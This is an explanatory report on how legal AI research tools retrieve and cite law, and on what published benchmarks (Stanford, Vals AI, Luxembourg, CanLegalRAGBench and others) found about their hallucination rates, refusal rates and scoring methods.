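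In the Canadian test, BM25's first ten results contained 19 percent of the documents that the benchmark counted as relevant. The best set-up for each embedding model found 41 to 46 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BM25, because it searched whole judgments while the embedding models searched passages and had help from further steps. Combining BM25 with embeddings did worse than embeddings alone. Other researchers still rate keyword search highly for law, and Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues (2025) chose BM25 for that reason in *CoCoLex*. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) found that embedding search suited most of the defenders' queries, but that many lawyers still typed keywords as they would in an older database. Those keyword queries had the highest rate of unhelpful results, at 38 percent.

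Both methods look for text that resembles the question, which may not be the text that governs it. One Canadian query came from someone whose former partner kept entering the house, even after the police had been called. Two systems returned a passage about police officers entering a murder suspect's trailer without permission. Both situations involve a home, an unwelcome entry and the police, but in the passage the police are the ones entering, and the legal issue is different. In the American tests, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, using a source that defined the unrelated term "moral turpitude".

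Sometimes the system has to do legal analysis before it can search. When Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law.

A question about abortion law matches both *Dobbs* and thirty years of opinions that apply *Casey*, but neither a BM25 score nor an embedding shows that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey* and displaced those opinions.

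### Re-ranking and filtering by court and date

Many systems add a second model that reads the question together with each passage on a shortlist and reorders the list. This re-ranking is too slow for a whole collection but can catch differences that the first search missed. Zhao and colleagues had their re-ranker sort four times as many documents as they needed. The re-ranker consistently improved the results of the embedding model from the same company, but it helped two other embedding models mainly when the passages were long.

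Re-rankers can also be biased towards newer material. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers attached invented dates to passages without changing the text, and language models used as re-rankers moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. That bias would happen to help with the abortion question. It would give the wrong answer if police had a German driver's blood taken in March 2017 without a judge's order, even though a judge was available. The police needed an order then, because the law that lets them do without one in such cases only took effect that August.

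A filter removes everything outside the chosen courts or dates. Admitting only decisions later than *Dobbs* would remove most opinions that apply *Casey*, but it would also remove sound older decisions on other subjects, and it would still admit any new opinion that recounts the *Casey* test as history. The right date may also differ between issues in a single lawsuit. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) discusses medical cases, in which a court judges a doctor's negligence by the knowledge and law of the time but decides what caused the injury by the latest knowledge available when the hearings close. A system that always used the newest source would therefore judge negligence by knowledge that did not exist when the doctor acted.

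Filtering by court can exclude binding decisions. A filter for Ohio courts, for example, would exclude the US Supreme Court, whose decisions on federal law bind them, unless the designer has recorded which courts bind which. Without that record, the model has to work out the courts' rank from the text, which the tools tested in 2024 did badly. Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

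### Using citator flags

A retrieval system can use a citator's warnings by dropping flagged cases, passing the warnings to the model or showing them to the user. Dropping flagged cases is simple, but it discards cases that are unsound on one point and valid on others. Passing the warnings to the model keeps those cases available but relies on the model to work out which part is no longer good law.

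None of this would have been enough for the abortion question, since *Reynolds* had no negative flag. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake about searching a car for a driver's identity documents. It described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. Because *Lopez* itself is valid, a system would have to look up every case that a passage mentions and establish whether the passage follows or rejects it to catch the error.

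Leaving out the citation is worse, as when Westlaw's tool once qualified a rule about the powers of courts without citing a source for the qualification. The wording appeared only in a search result below the answer, from a Missouri case that the state's Supreme Court had overruled on that issue.

### Writing the answer, or declining to

The model receives the question and the selected passages, then writes an answer with citations. It can cite each source as it writes, which keeps each statement close to the passage it came from. Alternatively, the software can add citations afterwards. This lets it check them against a database, but it may attach a source that merely resembles the sentence.

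The model also has to distinguish a court's own conclusions from the losing arguments it describes. Westlaw's tool stated that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was. In another answer, it presented a trial court's ruling on emotional harm as the view of the Alaska Supreme Court, which had reversed that ruling.

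A model may rely on what it learned in training even when the retrieved passage is clear. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may have been trained on far more text supporting a broad rule than supporting the exception in the passage. This could explain Ask Practical Law AI's answer about abortion, since much of the legal writing used to train a model of that period would have treated *Casey* as the law. Outsiders cannot confirm this explanation because the tool lists the documents it retrieved but doesn't show which passages the model received.

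If the documents do not settle the question, the system should decline to answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses the term "abstention failure" for a wrong answer given when the model should have declined. Making a system more cautious prevents some of these errors but also makes it less useful. Ask Practical Law AI seldom made false statements when a question had a false premise, mainly because it refused to answer most such questions. A simple rule, such as declining when no passage matches the question well, would not have helped with the abortion question, because the outdated passages match it very well. The system would have to detect that some of its sources conflict and then determine which one prevails.

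### Which stage is at fault

CanLegalRAGBench tests how well a system answers questions separately from how well it searches. Zhao and colleagues had a language model generate 532 realistic questions from Canadian court decisions, and law students and a paralegal wrote reference answers. Three models then answered each question twice, once with passages from the decisions behind the reference answers and once with what the system's own search had found. Another model split each answer into individual claims and checked them against the documents and the reference answer.

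| Model | Claims supported by the documents: right documents | Claims supported by the documents: system's own search | Claims matching the expert answer: right documents | Claims matching the expert answer: system's own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 77% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma | 80% | 74% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen | 75% | 71% | 58% | 42% |

When the models had to search for the relevant decisions instead of being given them, the share of answers that resembled the expert's fell by 14 to 16 percentage points. Searching had much less effect on whether the claims followed from the documents supplied. At least a fifth of the claims lacked support even when the models had the right decisions, so many would still lack support if only the search improved.

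These figures do not show how often the answers were legally wrong. A true detail counts as a mismatch if the expert left it out, and the models wrote long answers, averaging more than 14,000 characters for Qwen. A mismatch that follows a different search result is also not always an error, since several decisions may support the same point. When experts reviewed the search results for 30 questions, they found relevant documents that the automatic scoring had penalised. The first round did not remove all search errors, because the system still had to pick passages from within the right decisions.

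Zhao and colleagues also read 25 unsupported claims from the best model in each round. About 58 percent of the first set and 40 percent of the second were real errors, such as misapplied legal tests or "may not" in place of "shall not". The rest were mostly reasonable background, conclusions or syntheses that the checking model had failed to match to a passage. From this they estimate that 8 to 29 percent of all claims were hallucinated. The range is wide because the lower figure counts 40 percent of the best-scoring model's unsupported claims as errors, while the upper figure counts all of the worst-scoring model's.

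Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, attribute more of the errors to retrieval. They wrote 100 questions about an Australian criminal law manual and tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models. Average correctness ranged from 74 to 94 percent depending on the embedding model, but switching the language model changed it by less than two percentage points. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the best-performing embedding model. In the Canadian test, that model did slightly worse than its competitors.

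The conclusion that search matters most also depends on what the study compared. It used two leading language models of similar strength but embedding models that differed widely, so the embedding models were bound to account for more of the variation. The questions also deliberately avoided the manual's wording, which made searching harder. On the other hand, one language model produced unsupported answers about twice as often as the other (11.3 against 5.7 percent), and the gap nearly closed when both had the best search results. Poor search results can therefore cause errors that look like the language model's own.

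Commercial tools also differ in why they hallucinate. Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it listed and judged what had contributed to each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 20 percent in Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent and 61 percent, respectively. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

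### Does law need a different kind of search?

De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that better embeddings cannot cure these failures. Whether a rule applies depends on the date, its place in the legal hierarchy and the official act that gave it force, and similarity of meaning measures none of these. The analysis names three resulting defects:

- "Mereological blindness" is the loss of the connection between a part and the whole, as with the sub-item about churches.
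- "Diachronic blindness" is the inability to reconstruct the law on a given date. Brazil added housing to its constitutional list of social rights in 2000. Someone asking about 1999 needs the older list, whose embedding is almost identical to that of the newer one.
- "Causal opacity" is the absence of the chain of official acts behind a rule. The text of Brazil's presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988. But its Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that a sentence could begin after a conviction on appeal, reversed itself in 2009, did so again in 2016 and returned to the 2009 position in 2019.

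De Martim's remedy is to store legal provisions and their versions as the basic units, with text attached to them. Each amendment or ruling gets its own record, and the system keeps the date a rule took effect separate from the date officials recorded it. Software then retrieves the law through fixed functions, such as one that returns a section as it stood on a given day. A language model may interpret the question and write the answer, but it does not decide which version was in force. De Martim proposed such functions earlier in *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025).

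If two versions of a section differ by one word, a similarity score gives no good reason to choose one over the other, so a retrieval system needs another way to find the version in force on the relevant date. Prior and colleagues tested systems on 312 questions about German statutes. In one, a tenant emailed an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. The objection was valid because the law had no longer required a signed letter since 1 January, but a model trained before the change would tend to get this wrong. Other questions, such as one about a driver's blood sample, required an old version of the law. The researchers' systems extracted the date of the events from the question and searched only the versions in force at that time, which substantially improved the answers to every type of question. Searching the web gave inconsistent gains and often led models to apply current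 law to past events.

The experiment also weakens de Martim's broader claim that designers must build structure, dates and official history into a system together because they do not combine well when added separately. Prior and colleagues added a date filter to fairly ordinary retrieval, and it worked. But they did not test the other two defects, and their questions contained a date for the system to find, whereas real clients may not know which date matters.

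De Martim shows that similarity search cannot guarantee the right version, but does not compare working systems or measure how often the search returns the wrong one. De Martim also attributes too much of the problem to search. In both the Canadian test and the Westlaw results, models misread or went beyond documents they already had.

The proposed design would also shift much of the difficulty to the people who maintain the records. De Martim acknowledges that the design is only as reliable as the records are accurate, that building them takes legal expertise, and that a person has to decide when a later ruling has implicitly undermined an earlier one. The analysis deals mainly with statutes and constitutions. For the abortion question, a good record would help by showing that *Dobbs* overruled *Casey*, but it would not settle how broadly to read a holding, which lawyers often disagree about.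 The only evidence offered that the full design can be built is de Martim's own earlier work, and de Martim concedes that no widely documented system yet meets every requirement.

There is therefore a strong case for strict date filters on legislation, but justifying a complete rebuild of legal search would still require a direct comparison with ordinary systems that have good dates, court data and citator records.

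### Making the model copy

CoCoLex works on the writing stage. Each time the model chooses its next word, the method combines two sets of probabilities. One is the model's own. The other favours words in the supplied passages. As the model reads those passages, it forms an internal numerical state at each word, and CoCoLex stores the state together with the word that came next. During writing, it looks for the stored states closest to the current one and raises the probability of the words that followed them. The combination is:

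p(next word) = λ × p(model) + (1 − λ) × p(copy)

The weight λ rises with the model's confidence. It equals exp(−H), where H measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, from 0 when the model is certain to 1 when every word is equally likely. The method also smooths λ over recent words to avoid jumps.

Santosh and colleagues tested CoCoLex on five legal datasets with two small language models. With the general-purpose model, Mistral 7B, CoCoLex raised an automatic score for faithfulness to the source by 1 to 6 points out of 100, and a score for agreement with the reference answer by 3 to 16. A legal expert also rated answers to 25 questions about European human rights judgments. On a five-point scale, average faithfulness rose from 4.24 to 4.44 and correctness from 4.40 to 4.64. Generating answers with CoCoLex took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long.

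Since H cannot exceed 1, λ never falls below about 0.37, and it is usually much higher. If a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 words gives ten of them equal probability and all the others near zero, copying gets only about 20 percent of the weight. If the model is certain of the next word, copying gets almost none. CoCoLex therefore helps most when the model is uncertain, and would do little when it reproduces *Casey* from its training with high confidence.

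Santosh and colleagues also gave the models the right documents from the start. If a model were given the wrong passage from *Reynolds*, copying could make it reproduce the outdated test more faithfully. The method needs access to the model's internal states, so a company that rents a closed model from another developer generally cannot use it.

### Agents that search repeatedly

A research agent is a language model that can search, read the results and decide what to search for next. For the abortion question, a good agent might find *Reynolds*, trace the test to *Casey*, look up what happened to *Casey* and find *Dobbs*. A system that searches only once can't follow up on its results in this way.

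*Legal-R1* (2026) describes an agent that chooses at each turn whether to search statutes, search precedents or stop. After every result, it reassesses what evidence is missing. *LRAS* (2026) has the agent first judge whether it already knows enough to answer, and search only if it does not. This avoids unnecessary searches but is risky when the model's knowledge is out of date. For example, an agent that is confident the undue-burden test still governs abortion restrictions may not search, and so miss that *Dobbs* overturned it.

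*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) credits LRAS and another legal agent, L-MARS, with significant gains over models that do not search. It notes that neither learned during training to keep its sources consistent in time, and that both rely on web search, the method that gave unstable results on the German questions. Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler repeated search, in which a model drafts an answer, uses the draft as the next query and repeats this three times. On average, this found relevant cases only slightly better than a single embedding search. The drafts may help by translating a layperson's words into legal terms, but an outdated draft could steer the next search towards outdated cases.

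Agents leave a record of their searches, which makes it easier to see where an answer came from. But an agent can still skip a necessary step. De Martim warns that an agent may retrieve the right version of a provision without checking whether a court has since reinterpreted it, or may write a database query that runs without error but doesn't exclude repealed law. Fixed search functions prevent the faulty query. To prevent the missed check, the software must make certain steps mandatory, such as looking up the later history of every case before the agent may rely on it. An agent also cannot find what the collection lacks. For example, one public defender's query about *Counterman v. Colorado* required an index of all state case law, with a record of each opinion's publication status.

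### What the companies say about their own systems

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have described their designs mostly in general terms. The statements here are the companies' own, as Magesh and colleagues recorded them in 2023 and 2024. Both companies have changed their products since.

According to Thomson Reuters, AI-Assisted Research retrieves cases, statutes and regulations from Westlaw and also uses its headnotes, subject classification and KeyCite markers. Headnotes are editors' summaries of the points of law in a case, so they could help a model find the holding. The company said its "checks and balances" ensured that answers were "grounded in good law". It said Ask Practical Law AI returned information only from a library of more than 90,000 resources, created and maintained by over 650 lawyers.

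LexisNexis said that Lexis+ AI had access to the company's whole repository, including cases, codes, agency decisions and treatises, and grounded its answers in a "closed universe of authoritative content". It also said that every prompt passed through at least "five crucial checkpoints".

The abortion answers contained errors even though their sources fit such descriptions. *Reynolds* belongs in any collection of authoritative content, and the three Practical Law articles came from the promised library. The companies published few of the details that would help a buyer predict these errors, such as how the system divides documents, whether it filters by court and date before passing text to the model, and how it handles conflicting sources. A buyer can ask for these details but will still have to test the tool.

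## What published tests of legal AI tools have found

Published tests have found errors in every legal AI tool they covered. A Stanford-led team found in 2024 that three research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of questions. In 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave AI products higher marks for legal research than it gave lawyers. Both results can be right, because the two teams tested different products on different questions and counted errors differently.

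### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues registered their 202 questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test. This stops researchers from keeping only the questions that a tool gets wrong. The one question they had already tried was about the undue-burden test for abortion laws. The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions asked about legal doctrines or what a case held. Some came from practice papers for the bar exam.
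- 70 questions depended on the court or the date, for instance because federal appeals courts disagree or the law had recently changed.
- 22 questions had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel.
- 30 questions asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They graded every answer by hand and counted it as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

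| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it so often gave no usable answer. The last column, calculated from the others, shows that nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports a similar rate for GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the study. A buyer therefore needs to know the refusal rate as well as the hallucination rate, because a tool that declined every question would never hallucinate.

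Across all the questions, GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the three products. It had no documents to work from, and the researchers had told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which may have added to its errors. The comparison suggests that retrieval reduces hallucination, but it does not show how much of the difference is due to retrieval.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more statements, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated. The length of Westlaw's answers may therefore explain part of its higher hallucination rate.

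Several of the errors reversed what a court had decided. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It also described *Doo v. Packwood* as finding a ban on running a grocery store in a building potentially unenforceable, although the appeal court had reversed the trial judge who took that view. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land without permission and cited *Byrd v. State*, but omitted that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down in that case.

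The tools also gave some very good answers. One question included the false premise that certain retaliation claims by employees had a six-year time limit. Lexis+ AI explained the mistake and cited the amended statute.

Even a careful answer key can go out of date. Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The researchers marked this as a hallucination because that circuit's appeals court had held the federal ban unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*, as the article the tool cited explained. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, about two months after the test, which made the tool's conclusion correct even though the tool had misstated its source.

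### What the vendors said, and what has changed

The study's first version did not include Westlaw's main research tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers' requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead, and a company spokesperson told Law360 that researching primary law was "not its intended use". After the first results came out, Thomson Reuters provided access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which also did worse than Lexis+ AI.

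Before the new results appeared, LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised that Lexis+ AI was more than three times as accurate as the Thomson Reuters product. Lexis+ AI was about one and a half times as accurate as AI-Assisted Research. LexisNexis also wrote that a new version of its assistant addressed many of the problems the study found, but gave no test results for that version.

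Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90 percent accurate in its own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, who wrote the reply, suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. This is a fair criticism, but the company did not publish its questions, its grading rules or a breakdown of the results, so outsiders can't check the 90 percent figure.

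Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are not a sample of what lawyers normally ask, which only the vendors know. They chose hard questions to test the vendors' claims that retrieval had solved hallucination. The study convincingly refutes those claims, but it does not show that a third of the answers Westlaw's customers received in 2024 were false.

Published tests provide even less information about the products now on sale. LexisNexis released its second-generation assistant soon after the April 2024 tests, and Thomson Reuters has since rebuilt CoCounsel. Neither the 2025 Vals study nor a 2026 study from Luxembourg tested these newer products. In *There is no free benchmark*, accepted in October 2025, Guha, Zhang and colleagues wrote that little information exists about how the most widely marketed legal tools perform. Two of them, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, had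 also worked on the Stanford study. In July 2026, Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* described continuing calls for information about how likely and how serious these tools' errors are. A buyer has reason to ask which version of a product a quoted figure describes, and who tested it.

### The Vals study of lawyers and AI

Vals AI's *VLAIR* legal research study, published in October 2025, compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 questions about American law. The products were ChatGPT and three tools made for lawyers, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Large law firms, including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss, supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers from another US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any research tools except generative AI.

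Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people marked each answer on accuracy (50 percent of the total), the quality of the cited sources (40 percent) and presentation (10 percent). The AI products' answers scored 74 to 78 percent overall, and the lawyers' answers scored 69 percent.

ChatGPT and the legal products were equally accurate, at about 80 percent, but the legal products scored six points higher on sources. ChatGPT searched the open web, whereas legal products often search only their own databases. Web access probably helped ChatGPT on questions that needed the latest information, the only type on which it had the better sources. All but one of the participants did much worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

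The sample questions help explain the lawyers' lower score. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission regulates nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave a short answer that left out most of the exceptions and scored 18 percent. The AI products described the exceptions at length and scored 80 to 100 percent. The lawyers did better on a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California. They recognised it as a securities question and got full marks, while some AI products treated it as a real estate question, and the AI scores ranged from 3 to 80 percent.

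Vals also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75 percent of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers did better on others by an average of 9 points. Those margins would give AI an overall lead of at least 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but its actual lead was 5 to 9 points. The margins must come from a different comparison, which Vals does not explain, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

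Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says that the three biggest AI legal research platforms did not participate, which weakens the study. According to Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’*, at least one major vendor did take part but then did not want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after a test, the published scores will tend to look better than the market as a whole. Vals also discloses that one or more participants are its customers.

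The answers in Vals AI's legal research benchmark dated from July 2025, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted vendors would object that three months is a long time in this field. The law can also change, as it did for a question about how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March, listed three states, but Colorado's law ended on 1 July. ChatGPT named only the two states whose laws were still in force, though it cited an article instead of the statutes.

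### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The main reason is scoring. Magesh and colleagues gave each answer a label, and one false statement was enough to make it a hallucination. Vals AI gave partial credit. An answer could earn two of three points for accuracy despite minor legal errors, and two of three for sources even if it cited law that a legislature had since replaced. If it was also well presented, it scored 70 percent:

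(2/3 × 50) + (2/3 × 40) + 10 = 70

That answer counts as hallucinated under the Stanford rules but scores slightly above the lawyers' average on the Vals scale. If a third of a tool's answers were like this and the rest were perfect, the tool would average 90 percent in the Vals study and have a hallucination rate of 33 percent in the Stanford study. An average score therefore does not show how many answers contain an error.

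The Vals questions were also easier in some respects. They came from everyday private practice, and each included an instruction on which body of law to search, such as "Search California primary law". Magesh and colleagues wanted hard cases, and the errors they looked for included wrong jurisdictions. Vals acknowledges that its instructions may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources.

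The two studies also compared the legal products with different general-purpose AI. GPT-4 in the Stanford study had no documents to draw on, but ChatGPT in the Vals study could search the web and ran on models more than a year newer. Unsurprisingly, ChatGPT came much closer to the legal products. Part of the improvement between the two studies is probably real, but nobody can work out how much from their headline figures.

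The Vals study also does not report whether the lawyers' errors and the AI products' errors were equally easy to notice. The lawyers lost marks partly for being brief, and a short, incomplete answer is a different problem from a detailed answer that misstates a holding. The result supports using AI for a first attempt at a research question, but not without checking its sources.

### One false claim in a long answer

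In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli of the University of Luxembourg studied eight experimental systems. Each combined one of two search methods, BM25 keyword search or an embedding model called E5, with one of four language models. The researchers measured the share of single statements that fail (the claim-level rate) and the share of answers with at least one failing statement (the answer-level rate).

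The systems answered 149 questions in English about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's Civil Code. Software split the answers into claims and failed any claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Answer-level failure rates ranged from 8 percent, for BM25 retrieval with GPT-5 on the Civil Code, to 48 percent, for E5 retrieval with the small model Llama 3.1 8B on the GDPR.

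The table shows results on the GDPR for four of the systems. The fourth column is a calculation of how many answers would fail if every answer had the average number of claims and each claim failed independently.

| System | Claims per answer | Claims that failed | Answers expected to fail | Answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
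| E5 with GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 42% | 36.2% |
| E5 with Llama | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

For BM25 with GPT-5, each claim has a 98.5 percent chance of passing. If claims failed independently, all 17.9 claims in an average answer would pass about 76 percent of the time (0.985^17.9), so about 24 percent of answers would contain a failure. Only 30 of the 149 answers did, or 20.1 percent, mainly because failures cluster. The system made 51 failing claims, and 15 of the 30 answers with failures contained at least two of them, including one with five. Such clustering would be expected if a bad search result or an early misunderstanding affects several statements in the same answer.

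Failures cluster within answers more strongly than the gap between 24 and 20 percent suggests. The published claim-level rate is an average over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Across all claims pooled together, about 1.9 percent failed. At that rate, about 29 percent of answers would fail if failures were independent, rather than 24 percent.

The share of answers that contain a failure also depends on answer length. E5 with GPT-4 had twice the claim-level failure rate of BM25 with GPT-5, but the same number of its answers contained a failure because they were much shorter. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 98.5 percent of the claims passed in an average answer from BM25 with GPT-5, even though one answer in five contained a failure. The answer-level rate is more useful to someone who relies on a whole answer, and the claim-level rate is more useful for estimating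 how many corrections a reviewer will have to make.

A claim can fail without being false. Das and colleagues found that when E5 with GPT-5 was tested on the GDPR, 5.6 percent of claims failed but only 1.5 percent contradicted the evidence. At the answer level, the rates were 36.2 and 5.3 percent. Most of that system's failures were therefore statements that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Some of these may be good law, but a lawyer would still have to find a source for them.

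These figures need some caution because several of the "contradicted" rates are higher than the overall failure rates. BM25 with GPT-5 failed on 8.3 percent of the Civil Code answers but reportedly contradicted the evidence in 16.6 percent of them. The definitions imply that contradicted claims are a subset of failing ones, which would make this impossible. The two measures may come from different checking procedures. Das and colleagues list expert review of the labels as future work.

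They also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert and concluded that the main trends held, which is only partly true. On the Civil Code, the failure rate of BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent of answers, as high as that of one of the Llama systems. E5 with GPT-4 became the best system on both bodies of law, with failure rates of 4.2 and 8.5 percent. Small differences between good systems are a weak basis for a buyer's choice, because a new set of questions can change their order.

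The results do not fit well with another of their conclusions, that questions from non-experts are particularly difficult. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the systems failed less often on the original questions written from the point of view of ordinary citizens than on the legal experts' questions. This may be because the citizens' questions mostly asked for simple facts. Two systems did fail on more than 70 percent of the citizens' questions about the Civil Code, but both used weaker models.

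GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was released in August 2025, a year before the paper. The results are therefore better evidence of how errors spread across answers than of how often current products fail.

### Questions that assume something false

People without legal training are especially likely to ask questions based on a false premise. The tools in the Stanford study were most accurate on these questions. But in the Luxembourg test, all six systems that answered the expert's new GDPR questions did worse on false-premise questions than on general research questions. Between 12 and 54 percent of their false-premise answers contained a failing claim.

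The grading explains part of the difference. For false-premise questions only, Magesh and colleagues counted a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. The kind of premise probably matters too. Stealing sunlight from a solar panel is absurd, and no search will find a case that supports it. One of the Luxembourg questions asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but it contains many duties that sound similar, so a search will return plenty of text that a model can turn into a wrong answer.

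Some of the false premises in the Stanford study were also plausible. One question asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, and Lexis+ AI correctly explained that only intentional action can. Both studies had few questions of this type, so they show that a tool can correct a user's mistake, but not how reliably it does so.

### Tests from the second half of 2026

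Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests language models as research agents, which can search case law and the web for up to three hours per question. In one public example, a Virginia haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The cooling systems failed and the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the question is whether the haulage company can stop paying. Lawyers wrote the questions and listed the elements each correct answer must contain.

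Vals's main measure here used to give partial credit, but an answer now passes only if it contains every required element, because "a partially correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one". On 5 November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 55.8 percent of the 208 private test questions. Three others passed 55.3 percent, one question fewer. Questions have about nine required elements on average. A model with a 94 percent chance of getting each element right, independently of the others, would pass only 57 percent of nine-element questions.

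A true and well-sourced answer can fail this test because it leaves out one exception, so a failure is not the same as a hallucination. The Stanford team, by contrast, counted partial answers as correct. The test is useful because it penalises missing law, which a reader cannot discover by checking the cited sources. A judge model grades the answers, and Vals reports that its grades match the majority of three experts slightly more often than a single expert's do.

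Across all the models, the pass rate was 28 percent. It fell to 21 percent on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents, and every model did worse on these than on the rest. The pass rate was 27 percent on questions about whether a rule was still good law. Conflicting sources seem to be a bigger obstacle than outdated ones for agents that can search repeatedly.

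Newer and more expensive models did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score, but the first cost $0.59 per question and the second cost $23.06. A product that uses one of these models may do better or worse than the model did in this test, because it will have its own search tools and documents.

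Scores for the same model can also differ greatly between tests. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 4 of the 11 immigration questions in Legal Research Bench, but it came first in Vals AI's 262-question *Immigration Bench* with 75 percent. Eleven questions are too few to judge a model's knowledge of immigration law, and buyers should be wary of any ranking by practice area based on so few.

Vals and the funder NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reports the November 2026 results. The test used 252 scenarios under the laws of six states. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and another automated system scored the conversations against standards written by experts.

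The models met 78 to 87 percent of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30 to 50 percent of those for directing the person to a particular local service, such as a legal aid group. Most offered a national directory, which leaves the user to work out which organisation covers their area. The best overall score was 76 percent, below the 80 percent that Vals had set as the threshold for a dependable first contact. Because a program played the client, the test measures how the models handle a fairly cooperative conversation, not whether real people get help.

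*Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark that Scale AI built with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It tests 19 models on 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singaporean law. It also checks whether a model notices that it lacks information and needs to ask for it. Most of the other tests ask one complete question and grade one answer, so they would miss a tool's failure to ask the veteran with an appeal deadline who the other party was.

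A separate Singapore benchmark covers commercial legal tools, but its scores have circulated through a weak source, an anonymous post on the forum Legally India. The post, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, by a user named Guest, lists 39.2 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.5 percent for the legal product Lucio and 7.8 percent for Harvey, one of the best-known legal AI companies. It does not explain the questions or the scoring, so Harvey's low score could mean that its answers were wrong, that it declined to answer or that it had no access to Singaporean law. Without the benchmark's method, these scores are not a sound basis for choosing or rejecting a product.

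### What LegalBench scores leave out

Developers often quote results from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the 149 models in Vals AI's LegalBench ranking with 88.6 percent. At least 38 models were within five points of it, including one from March 2025, so the test no longer separates strong models well.

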